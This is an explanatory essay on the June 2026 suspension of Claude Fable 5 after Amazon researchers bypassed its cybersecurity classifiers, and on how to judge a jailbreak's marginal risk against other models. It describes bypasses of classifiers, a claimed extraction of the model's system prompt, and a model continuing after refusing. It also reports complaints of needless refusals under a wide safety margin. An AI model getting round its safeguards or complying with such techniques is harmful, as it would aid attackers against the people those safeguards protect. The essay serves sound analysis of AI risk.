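# How much a narrow jailbreak should count when other AI models can already do the same

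## The Fable 5 suspension and the question it raised

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of using an AI model that gets around its developer's safeguards. No developer has found a way to prevent all jailbreaks, so each time someone reports one, the developer (and sometimes a government) has to decide how serious it is. In June 2026 that decision became a public dispute. The US government put export controls on the two newest models from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. It argued that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find just as well, and that such a finding did not justify recalling a product.

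That defence relies on a general claim that a jailbreak counts for less when people can already get the same thing elsewhere. Examining the claim first requires some vocabulary.

### Terms

A model like Fable 5 has several layers of safeguards. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, limits who may use which version, and monitors use for signs of abuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Because classifiers can both block harmless requests and miss harmful ones, Anthropic sets its own to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this range of needless refusals the safety margin.

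A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours, so anyone who has it can make one forbidden request after another.

The forbidden requests in this case concern software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can abuse, and an exploit is code that does so. Looking for vulnerabilities is dual use, meaning it serves both defense and attack. A bank's engineer who wants to fix a flaw and a thief who wants to abuse it both have to find it first, so a classifier that sees only the request often cannot tell which of them is asking.

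The baseline is whatever tools, information and models an attacker is assumed to have already. Marginal risk is the risk that one more model or jailbreak adds to the baseline, and uplift is how much more a user can do with the model than without it. If a free tool already finds a certain flaw in a minute, a jailbroken model that finds the same flaw in a minute adds almost no marginal risk, however serious the flaw is. Open-weight models matter a lot in these comparisons because anyone can download them, run them and alter them, including by removing their safeguards, and no government can recall the copies.

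### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to its launch post, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public, and when one of its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected companies early access to Anthropic's strongest models so that they can find and patch holes in their own systems. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and only safeguards kept ordinary Fable 5 customers from using those capabilities.

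Anthropic did not call the safeguards perfect. Outsiders it had invited to attack them had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short first trial. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the US government several times that the release was coming, and the government had not objected.

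Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, having put in at least $13 billion since 2023, and supplies much of the company's computing. Amazon researchers found a bypass while testing Fable 5 in the days after its launch. The fullest account of what happened next is *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction that draws on more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the bypass with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. By this account, Jassy also stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other laboratories.

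Other accounts differ in the details. Axios' sources said Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report, and at least five other companies called officials between then and Friday morning. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Jassy himself also told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

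It is also unclear how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to the company for hours early on Friday 12 June and had failed to get it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's record. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, addressed to one company, and calls the step unprecedented.

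The letter's terms did not restrict American users. But US export rules also count giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign customers in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

### Talks and return

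Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, with Cairncross present. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to them, Politico reported two days later that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

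The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, to a set of US organisations on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that the company's work with officials had "yielded significant progress", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted from Bloomberg's reporting. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his stated reason, which was an evaluation by his department's export bureau of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July.

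Sources disagree by a day about how long the episode lasted. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, and Cybersecurity News (2026) both give 18 days, the difference between 12 June and 30 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says the controls were lifted 19 days after they began, which is the total if both the first and last days are counted. Fable's users were also without the model for about 19 days, from late on 12 June to 1 July.

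### What Amazon's researchers had found

On 12 June, the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said the company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the post that announced the model's return, says the bypass got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The earlier statement does not mention that exploit.

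Katie Moussouris gives the only detailed description from outside the companies and the government. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request and complied with another, which Moussouris regards as the kind that defenders make every day. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn the output into scripts that test whether a patch works.

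All the flaws Moussouris describes were already known, so the experiment could show that Fable's safeguards let such work through, but not that Fable could find new flaws in a stranger's software. The researchers also tested a weaker, publicly available model alongside Fable from the start. Moussouris does not report the key result in that piece, which is how the three models' outputs compared.

Very few people can check any of this. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) reported that the paper was not public in mid-June. Anthropic's post of 30 June describes the findings but does not reproduce the paper. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

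Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. According to Kahn (2026) in *‘Fix this code’*, an unnamed source told Axios that administration officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made matters worse. That remark does not address her technical description, and neither Kahn nor Axios reports any official publicly contradicting it. Still, Anthropic is a party to the dispute and chose the only independent reader, and the paper's authors have not spoken in public.

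### Anthropic's position

Anthropic made several claims on 12 June, some of which could be true even if others are false. It called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal, and the vulnerabilities minor, relatively simple and already known. It also said that other public models could discover them without a bypass, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models with the same level of capability. Its own later tests, of which it published a short summary, also suggested this. Anthropic concluded from its 12 June claims that the finding should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that such a standard, if applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

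That last step draws on Anthropic's general view of safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but thinks developers can keep successful ones narrow or resource-intensive and watch closely for those that get through. On this view, a narrow jailbreak a few days after launch is to be expected. Anthropic's post of 30 June goes further and places the finding inside the safety margin. It says the classifiers should have caught the request, but that the request was "routine defensive cybersecurity work" and gave no access to anything unique to Mythos.

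Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release. It wanted this done through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, and said the officials had so far given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic had a strong interest in being believed. It had just filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of $965 billion, and its most capable product was offline. That doesn't make its claims false, but most of what is publicly known about the bypass comes from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic showed the paper to.

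### The government's position

The government's case is harder to state because the government published so little of it. It did not release Lutnick's letter, but reporters from two news agencies saw copies and described it differently. Bloomberg's report, which appeared as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and only cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. Reuters, in a report carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the reason was an unacceptable risk that the models would be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The two accounts are consistent if Lutnick named a risk in the words of the regulation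 and offered no facts to support it. Neither agency quotes a passage about a jailbreak.

The account of the jailbreak comes from David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology and was formerly the administration's AI czar. He posted it on X on 13 June, saying it was what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his post. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had reported a way past the barrier that keeps users of the consumer model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Amodei declined, and the administration then acted "reluctantly". Sacks rejected the view that the bypass was minor, arguing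 that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

An anonymous official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said "this would have never happened" if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

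Together, these statements make a better argument than any official made in public. Anthropic itself said that the model behind Fable 5 was too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. Within days of the launch, a competent team had found a way past those safeguards. The team extracted little, but it had been working with known and planted flaws, and on the Friday afternoon nobody could be sure how much further the same approach would go. Meanwhile, the model was available to the whole world. On this reasoning, the fact that GPT-5.5 finds the same bugs does not resolve the concern, because a bypass of Fable 5 might unlock Mythos capabilities that GPT-5.5 lacks.

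The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the bypass led there or was likely to. The administration has shown no evidence of this, Anthropic denies it outright, and Moussouris describes nothing of the kind.

Officials also had grievances unrelated to the bypass. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Anthropic had told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that were to get Mythos, and one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos; Anthropic answered that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. Anthropic had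 also been in open conflict with the Pentagon for months over military uses of its models, though Sacks insisted that this played no part. Because officials had so many possible motives for the June order, it is a poor guide to how seriously the US government takes narrow jailbreaks in themselves.

### Outside reviewers

Most security professionals who spoke up sided with Anthropic. Moussouris denied that there had been even the narrow bypass Anthropic conceded, arguing that defenders want a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She also thought nobody could meaningfully remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence, and she expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

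Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the security start-up Corridor, organised an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed it by Sunday 14 June, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), and nearly 150 had signed by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the bypass had enabled only secure code review, which nobody should class as an offensive capability. They added that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do the same. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept, a first demonstration that a flaw is usable,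 into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that a user could not hand Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

The signatures are weaker evidence about the bypass than their number suggests. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. Their daily work made them experts on what current models can do with code, but they had to rely on her or Anthropic for what the report said.

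The letter also defends Fable 5 with an argument that Anthropic could hardly accept. It says that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good", as quoted by SC Media. Anthropic maintained throughout that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model and that the bypass never reached those abilities. If the letter is right, officials have little reason to set a special bar for Mythos, and even a deep jailbreak of Fable 5 would add only modestly to what attackers already have. How far the bypass went matters much more if Anthropic is right, because the safeguards would then be blocking access to abilities worth protecting.

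### The question

On 18 June four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). In the fifth, they asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model, whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same or a similar capability, and whether the department had evaluated all of them against the same standard.

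The members were asking for facts, but their request also raises the question of whether a finding matters if other models could have produced it. Anthropic focused on the output. An attacker who can get a list of bugs from GPT-5.5 is no better off getting it from Fable 5, so the harm is close to nil. The officials were concerned that the safeguard had failed, and they took the list as a sign of what else might get through the same gap. Anthropic and the officials can both be right about the same jailbreak. Deciding which concern should carry more weight for Fable 5 would require testing the bypass on a task that GPT-5.5 and the other models fail, and neither of Anthropic's two statements reports such a test.

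## Establishing what the jailbreak unlocked

A reviewer has to know what a jailbreak gives an attacker before comparing it with what other models do. The developer may hear of it through a screenshot, a research paper or a phone call from a chief executive, and "jailbreak" can mean anything from getting a model to tell a rude joke to getting it to produce a working attack. The reviewer can learn more with a few checks, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort.

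### Repeating the result

The reviewer first tries to reproduce the jailbreak. Anthropic's general bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, gives no reward for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, so the reviewer needs to run it many times and calculate a success rate. A technique that works once in two hundred tries is still a jailbreak, but each of the other 199 tries gives the developer a chance to detect the attempts through monitoring.

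Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used an automated scorer to flag apparently harmful answers from Anthropic's models. Franco then passed every flagged answer to a panel of five AI models from different vendors and counted only those that at least four rated as harmful. Only about 30% to 60% of Fable 5's flagged answers met that threshold, depending on the kind of attack. A single automated judge tends to over-report because it counts answers that open compliantly but contain nothing dangerous. The panel members also disagreed with one another. Across all the models tested, four judges each rated between 58% and 67% of the flagged answers as harmful, while the fifth rated 20% as harmful.

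The Amazon finding passes this check easily. Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and has never disputed that the technique worked. Anthropic also says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that would be hard to get without many runs.

### Confirming which model answered

This check is trivial with most models, but not with Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 answers some of the requests that the classifiers flag. Anthropic promised in its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, to tell users whenever this happened. But according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer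 itself.

When developers connect their own software to the model through the API, however, a flagged request gets no answer unless they have set up a retry on another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response carries a refusal marker and names the policy area. A tester who uses the API without this fallback can therefore be fairly sure that any answer came from Fable 5, whereas one who copies text from an app has to check the logs.

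Mixing up the two models can badly distort a result. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable refused, and at 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. By that arithmetic, Opus supplied about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score. On another test, with long tasks, the switch to Opus sometimes happened partway through a task, so one piece of work could contain output from both models.

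In jailbreak reports, this mix-up is likely to make Fable 5 look worse than it is. Franco found that Opus 4.8 complied noticeably more often with requests about exploit development and ransomware, where Fable 5's failure rate was near zero. A tester who overlooks the switch may blame Fable 5 for a weakness in Opus 4.8, an older model that was already on public sale.

### The launch-week claim

Anthropic raised this objection to the first public claim of a Fable 5 jailbreak, which was unrelated to Amazon. Less than 48 hours after the launch, a well-known anonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 had been "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to obtain useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots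 and a purported copy of the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. After examining the examples, it concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. If so, the jailbreak claim fails without any comparison to other models. Anthropic added that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it had refused in conversation, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and that its classifiers run separately and had remained active. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous material past the classifiers.

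Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports that Pliny openly listed a modified version of Opus 4.8 among the tools used. That fits Anthropic's remark that some of the text came from elsewhere, but it also makes the remark less damaging to Pliny's claim, which was that a combination of models had succeeded. An attacker who gets a forbidden answer this way doesn't care which model wrote it. Running the same set-up without Fable 5 and seeing what is missing from the result would settle the matter, but neither SecurityWeek nor Infobae reports that anyone did so.

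Infobae, drawing partly on a Time magazine profile, reports that Pliny began publishing techniques after several companies ignored private warnings. Pliny says the aim is to help people understand the risks before malicious users exploit them, and has also worked with OpenAI on strengthening its safeguards. That record is a reason to take Pliny seriously, but having a reputation for breaking models is also a reason to announce success early.

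Outsiders could not tell which account was right. Anthropic required Fable 5's users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so it was well placed to check where the text came from, while everyone else had screenshots. In the reply SecurityWeek reported, the company did not identify which outputs it was disowning. The example shows how a claim can fail the check, but the conclusion that this one failed rests on Anthropic's word.

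Part of the disagreement was about what the word "jailbreak" means. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Three weeks later it also called the Amazon finding a "jailbreak", while maintaining that the finding had involved only routine defensive work. Under the definition Anthropic gave SecurityWeek, the Amazon finding would not be a jailbreak either.

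Others used the word even more loosely. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* claims that eleven techniques from the bug-bounty firm's existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells security services, and the number of working techniques doesn't show what they unlocked.

### Checking that the output is correct and new

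Suppose a jailbroken model names fifty suspected flaws in a program and three are real. A novice couldn't pick out the three, and an expert who could might have found them without the model. In a post published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic similarly argues that when only some outputs work and it takes expertise to choose among them, the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. The company takes a similar approach in biology, where it grades jailbreak reports on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

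Amazon's researchers had a good design for this check, since their known and planted flaws gave them an answer key. But a model may recall a published flaw from its training data. It can't recall a newly planted one, but whoever plants it decides how hard it is to find. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has said how many flaws Fable 5 missed, or how many it reported that weren't there.

The reviewer must then check whether the information was already public. A quick search is enough for a general description of how explosives work. Software flaws are harder to check, because a flaw can be public when a working exploit for it is not. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or from the patch that fixes the flaw. So a model adds little by explaining a known flaw, but may add more by writing the missing exploit.

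The accounts of the Amazon work are least clear about what the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic says Fable 5 wrote the one piece of exploit code. Moussouris, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, describes test scripts that "could be turned into proof of concept code" through several stages. Both accounts may be accurate if they refer to different outputs. But if people did the skilled part of the work, the jailbreak unlocked less than the finished code suggests.

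### Trying fresh targets

The examples in a report are ones that worked, chosen by the person who found the technique, so the reviewer has to try it on new material to learn how broadly it works. The reviewer can sensibly start with another program that contains the same type of flaw, then try other types of flaw, and then other kinds of task, such as writing malware. A technique that fails the first test works only on a single flaw. If it passes every test, the developer has a much larger problem, partly because a real attack usually takes several different steps and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

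In its biology programme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It supplies the harmful questions itself, which prevents cherry-picking.

Amazon's technique worked on several flaws in both old and new code, so it was not limited to one bug. It is hard to say how broadly it works, because Anthropic has not published a list of the tasks people tried it on.

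### Four categories of use

Once it is clear what the technique produced, the reviewer next decides how dangerous that kind of output is. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| Category | Two examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block all of it |
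| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; penetration testing (an authorised attack to test a system's defences) | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Let many requests through, but still block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches | Let it through; any block is likely to be a mistake |

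The prohibited category includes some activities with legitimate uses. Security teams regularly practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic forbids it because it is so common in real attacks. In the high-risk category, the same action may be a crime or legitimate paid work, depending on who does it and with whose permission.

Repairing a flaw can fall into any of three of the four categories. It is benign if the flaw is simple or somebody has already identified it. If the model has to find the flaw first, the task is low-risk or high-risk dual use, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Kahn points out that Fable 5 had to locate the flaws in the Amazon case in order to patch them, so an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses.

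### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

The categories describe what Anthropic would like to block. Its classifiers can only approximate that, so the company adds the safety margin. The margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use. Widening it blocks more of the harmful requests that look mild, but also causes more needless refusals.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that the model refused even to read a blog post that was only tangentially about cybersecurity. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flags harmless coding and debugging even more often. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most of the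 organisations this hampers will never qualify for Mythos.

The margin also means that getting past a classifier and reaching something dangerous are different achievements. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak on this basis:

- A **minor jailbreak** gets a request past the classifiers, but the request lies inside the safety margin, or sometimes in ambiguous territory just beyond it.
- A **narrow harmful jailbreak** unlocks some specific behaviour that the classifiers exist to stop. Anthropic usually considers these of low to moderate severity, because the attacker can do little else with them.
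- A **universal jailbreak** unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

As of 30 June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor and said nobody had found a universal one.

The scheme puts two different properties on one scale. One is how harmful the unlocked behaviour is, and the other is how many behaviours the technique unlocks. A jailbreak that produces working ransomware and nothing else is as narrow as can be, and nobody would call it minor. So Anthropic's statement of 12 June that the Amazon jailbreak was narrow did not by itself show that it was harmless. The scheme also has no obvious place for a technique that works on a hundred different tasks, all of them inside the margin. (Anthropic's later severity scores treat capability and breadth separately.)

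The exploit code makes the Amazon finding hard to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, which would point to a narrow harmful jailbreak. But the code only demonstrated a known flaw, and defenders use such demonstrations to check that a patch works, which favours the milder grade of "minor". Anthropic's example of a clearly harmful request is much more ambitious: building a chain of several exploits. The company also found that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. However, its published rules make an exception for what other models can do only when the task is finding flaws, and contain no similar exception for exploits. Grading the finding as a whole "minor" is defensible, but requires some interpretation.

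### The line between high-risk and low-risk

Because of that exception, finding a vulnerability is high-risk under Anthropic's rules if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if they can. The model may do exactly the same work in both cases. A reviewer therefore can't finish establishing what the jailbreak unlocked without checking what other models can do.

Anthropic has a decent reason for drawing the line there. When several other models can find the same flaws, a refusal by Fable 5 mostly inconveniences defenders. The company also cites the long-held view among security professionals that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

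But the rule is hard to apply. A classifier has to judge a request to search some code before anyone knows what flaws the code contains, let alone whether GPT-5.5 would have found them. A classifier that checks the answer has more information, but it would still need current information about what every rival model can do. This is partly why Anthropic has a safety margin. It can't separate the easy flaws from the hard ones in advance, so it blocks many requests that would have turned up only easy ones.

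Anthropic's wording is also ambiguous. It says it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding types of flaw that "no other model can identify", and is happy for it to find those that "many widely available models" can. It doesn't say what should happen when one rival finds the flaw on one attempt in ten. Anthropic also aims to block the model from finding very complex flaws that typically only top human experts can identify. Several public models might still be able to find such a flaw, in which case it should be blocked under one test and allowed under the other.

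In its defence, Anthropic says that the Amazon jailbreak reached only low-risk behaviour and that other models could find the same flaws. For the flaw-finding, these are largely one point, since it counts as low-risk because other models can do it too. If the comparison with other models turned out to be wrong, that part of the finding would also move up a category.

Anthropic has also loosened its restrictions since June. According to its documentation, Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026 as the successor to Fable 5, allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Much of what Amazon's researchers used a bypass to get from Fable 5 would therefore be permitted on Fable 5.1. Anthropic still intends the classifiers to block the other dual-use requests that they blocked on Fable 5, which would include writing exploits.

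## Choosing what to compare the model with

Under Anthropic's rules, finding a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models can find it too, so anyone who applies the rules has to decide which models to count. A rival model might refuse a request until it is jailbroken. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed will comply every time, but may do the work less well. The same finding can therefore look harmless or serious depending on which model it is compared with.

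### The formula

Marginal risk is the difference between two quantities:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the jailbreak − expected harm without it*

Expected harm is the average damage over everything that might happen, with more likely outcomes counting for more. A reviewer can estimate it roughly by multiplying the number of people who attempt an attack by the share who succeed and by the average damage of a success. A jailbreak can raise any of these numbers. To judge a whole model instead of a jailbreak, the reviewer compares a world that has the model to one that doesn't.

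The baseline is what attackers would have used if the jailbreak didn't exist. The reviewer has to estimate this because nobody can observe it. The baseline always includes the same model with its safeguards working, since attackers could still send it requests that the classifiers let through. It should also include any other working jailbreaks of that model.

The reviewer can choose which other tools to include in the baseline. Each useful tool added raises the expected harm without the jailbreak, and so shrinks the marginal risk. This gives a developer under investigation a reason to want more tools included, and an agency that has already ordered a recall a reason to want fewer.

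### Where the method comes from

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the method that AI policy debates now draw on. They adapted it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Some of them had already written a policy brief on the idea. The brief invited people to ask what open models add to the risk from closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia convening on open AI.

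The 25 authors wanted to make arguments about open-weight releases more productive. Researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions from the same facts. An open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, which sounded alarming, but so could the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
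2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, after allowing for those existing risks and defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

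One of Kapoor and colleagues' worked examples is close to the Fable 5 case because it concerns automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for penetration testing. Defenders could use the same tools, and also had bug bounties and layered defences. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated such searches with open models, and rated the marginal risk as low.

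The rating, from February 2024, depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By June 2026 Anthropic was keeping Mythos 5 from the general public because of its abilities in this field, so the rating can't be used to judge Fable 5, though the steps themselves are less out of date.

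Kapoor and colleagues' method needs some adjustment for a jailbreak. A developer can't take back an open-weight model, but it can patch a jailbreak and watch for people using it, so a reviewer has to count these measures among the possible defences. Kapoor and colleagues warned that the method isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing the model and the downsides of withholding it, and covers only the dangers people have already identified. For the same reasons, it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to recall one.

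They also allowed more than one baseline. An analyst could compare an open release with the present state of the world, or with a hypothetical alternative such as the developer selling access to the model through its own service. They wrote that an analyst making the second comparison should not assume the closed service is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

### One finding against six baselines

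An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose reviewers give a jailbroken model 100 programs, each with one serious flaw, and it finds 60. With its safeguards working, the same model refuses every request. Suppose also that 100 attackers each target one of these programs, and that each flaw an attacker finds costs the victims $10,000 on average. If all the attackers use the jailbreak, the expected harm is $600,000.

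The table calculates marginal risk by subtracting the harm attackers could do without the jailbroken model from the harm they could do with it. In this simplified comparison, the jailbroken model finds every flaw that the alternatives find. A marginal risk of $400,000 or more counts as serious, one of at least $100,000 but less than $400,000 as moderate, and anything smaller as minor.

| Baseline | Flaws found without the jailbreak | Marginal risk | Verdict |
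|---|---|---|---|
| Public information and ordinary tools | 10 | $500,000 | Serious |
| The developer's previous model | 35 | $250,000 | Moderate |
| A rival model as sold | 55 | $50,000 | Minor |
| The rival model after a jailbreak | 60 | $0 | Adds nothing |
| An open-weight model with its safeguards removed | 45 | $150,000 | Moderate |
| The tools of 2021 | 5 | $550,000 | Serious |

The model, the technique, the victims and the $600,000 of damage are the same in every row. A marginal risk of zero means only that the attackers would have done that damage anyway.

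Comparing the jailbreak with search engines, fuzzers and published reports of software flaws shows how much it offers someone who uses no AI, which is useful to know about a beginner. But this comparison overstates how much the jailbreak adds if the beginner could get the same help from a rival's chatbot.

A developer can test its own previous model more easily than other developers' models. It can use identical settings and switch the safeguards off, so the comparison shows fairly cleanly what the latest upgrade added. The comparison shows less about what attackers gain, because they benefit from the older model only if it is still available and will answer them. And if the older model was already dangerous, a slightly more dangerous one can look acceptable.

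If an attacker can get the same result from a rival model without a jailbreak, that is strong evidence that the jailbreak adds little. The reviewer has to test the version of the rival model that anyone can buy, because a rival's equivalent of the restricted Mythos 5 would not show what the public can do.

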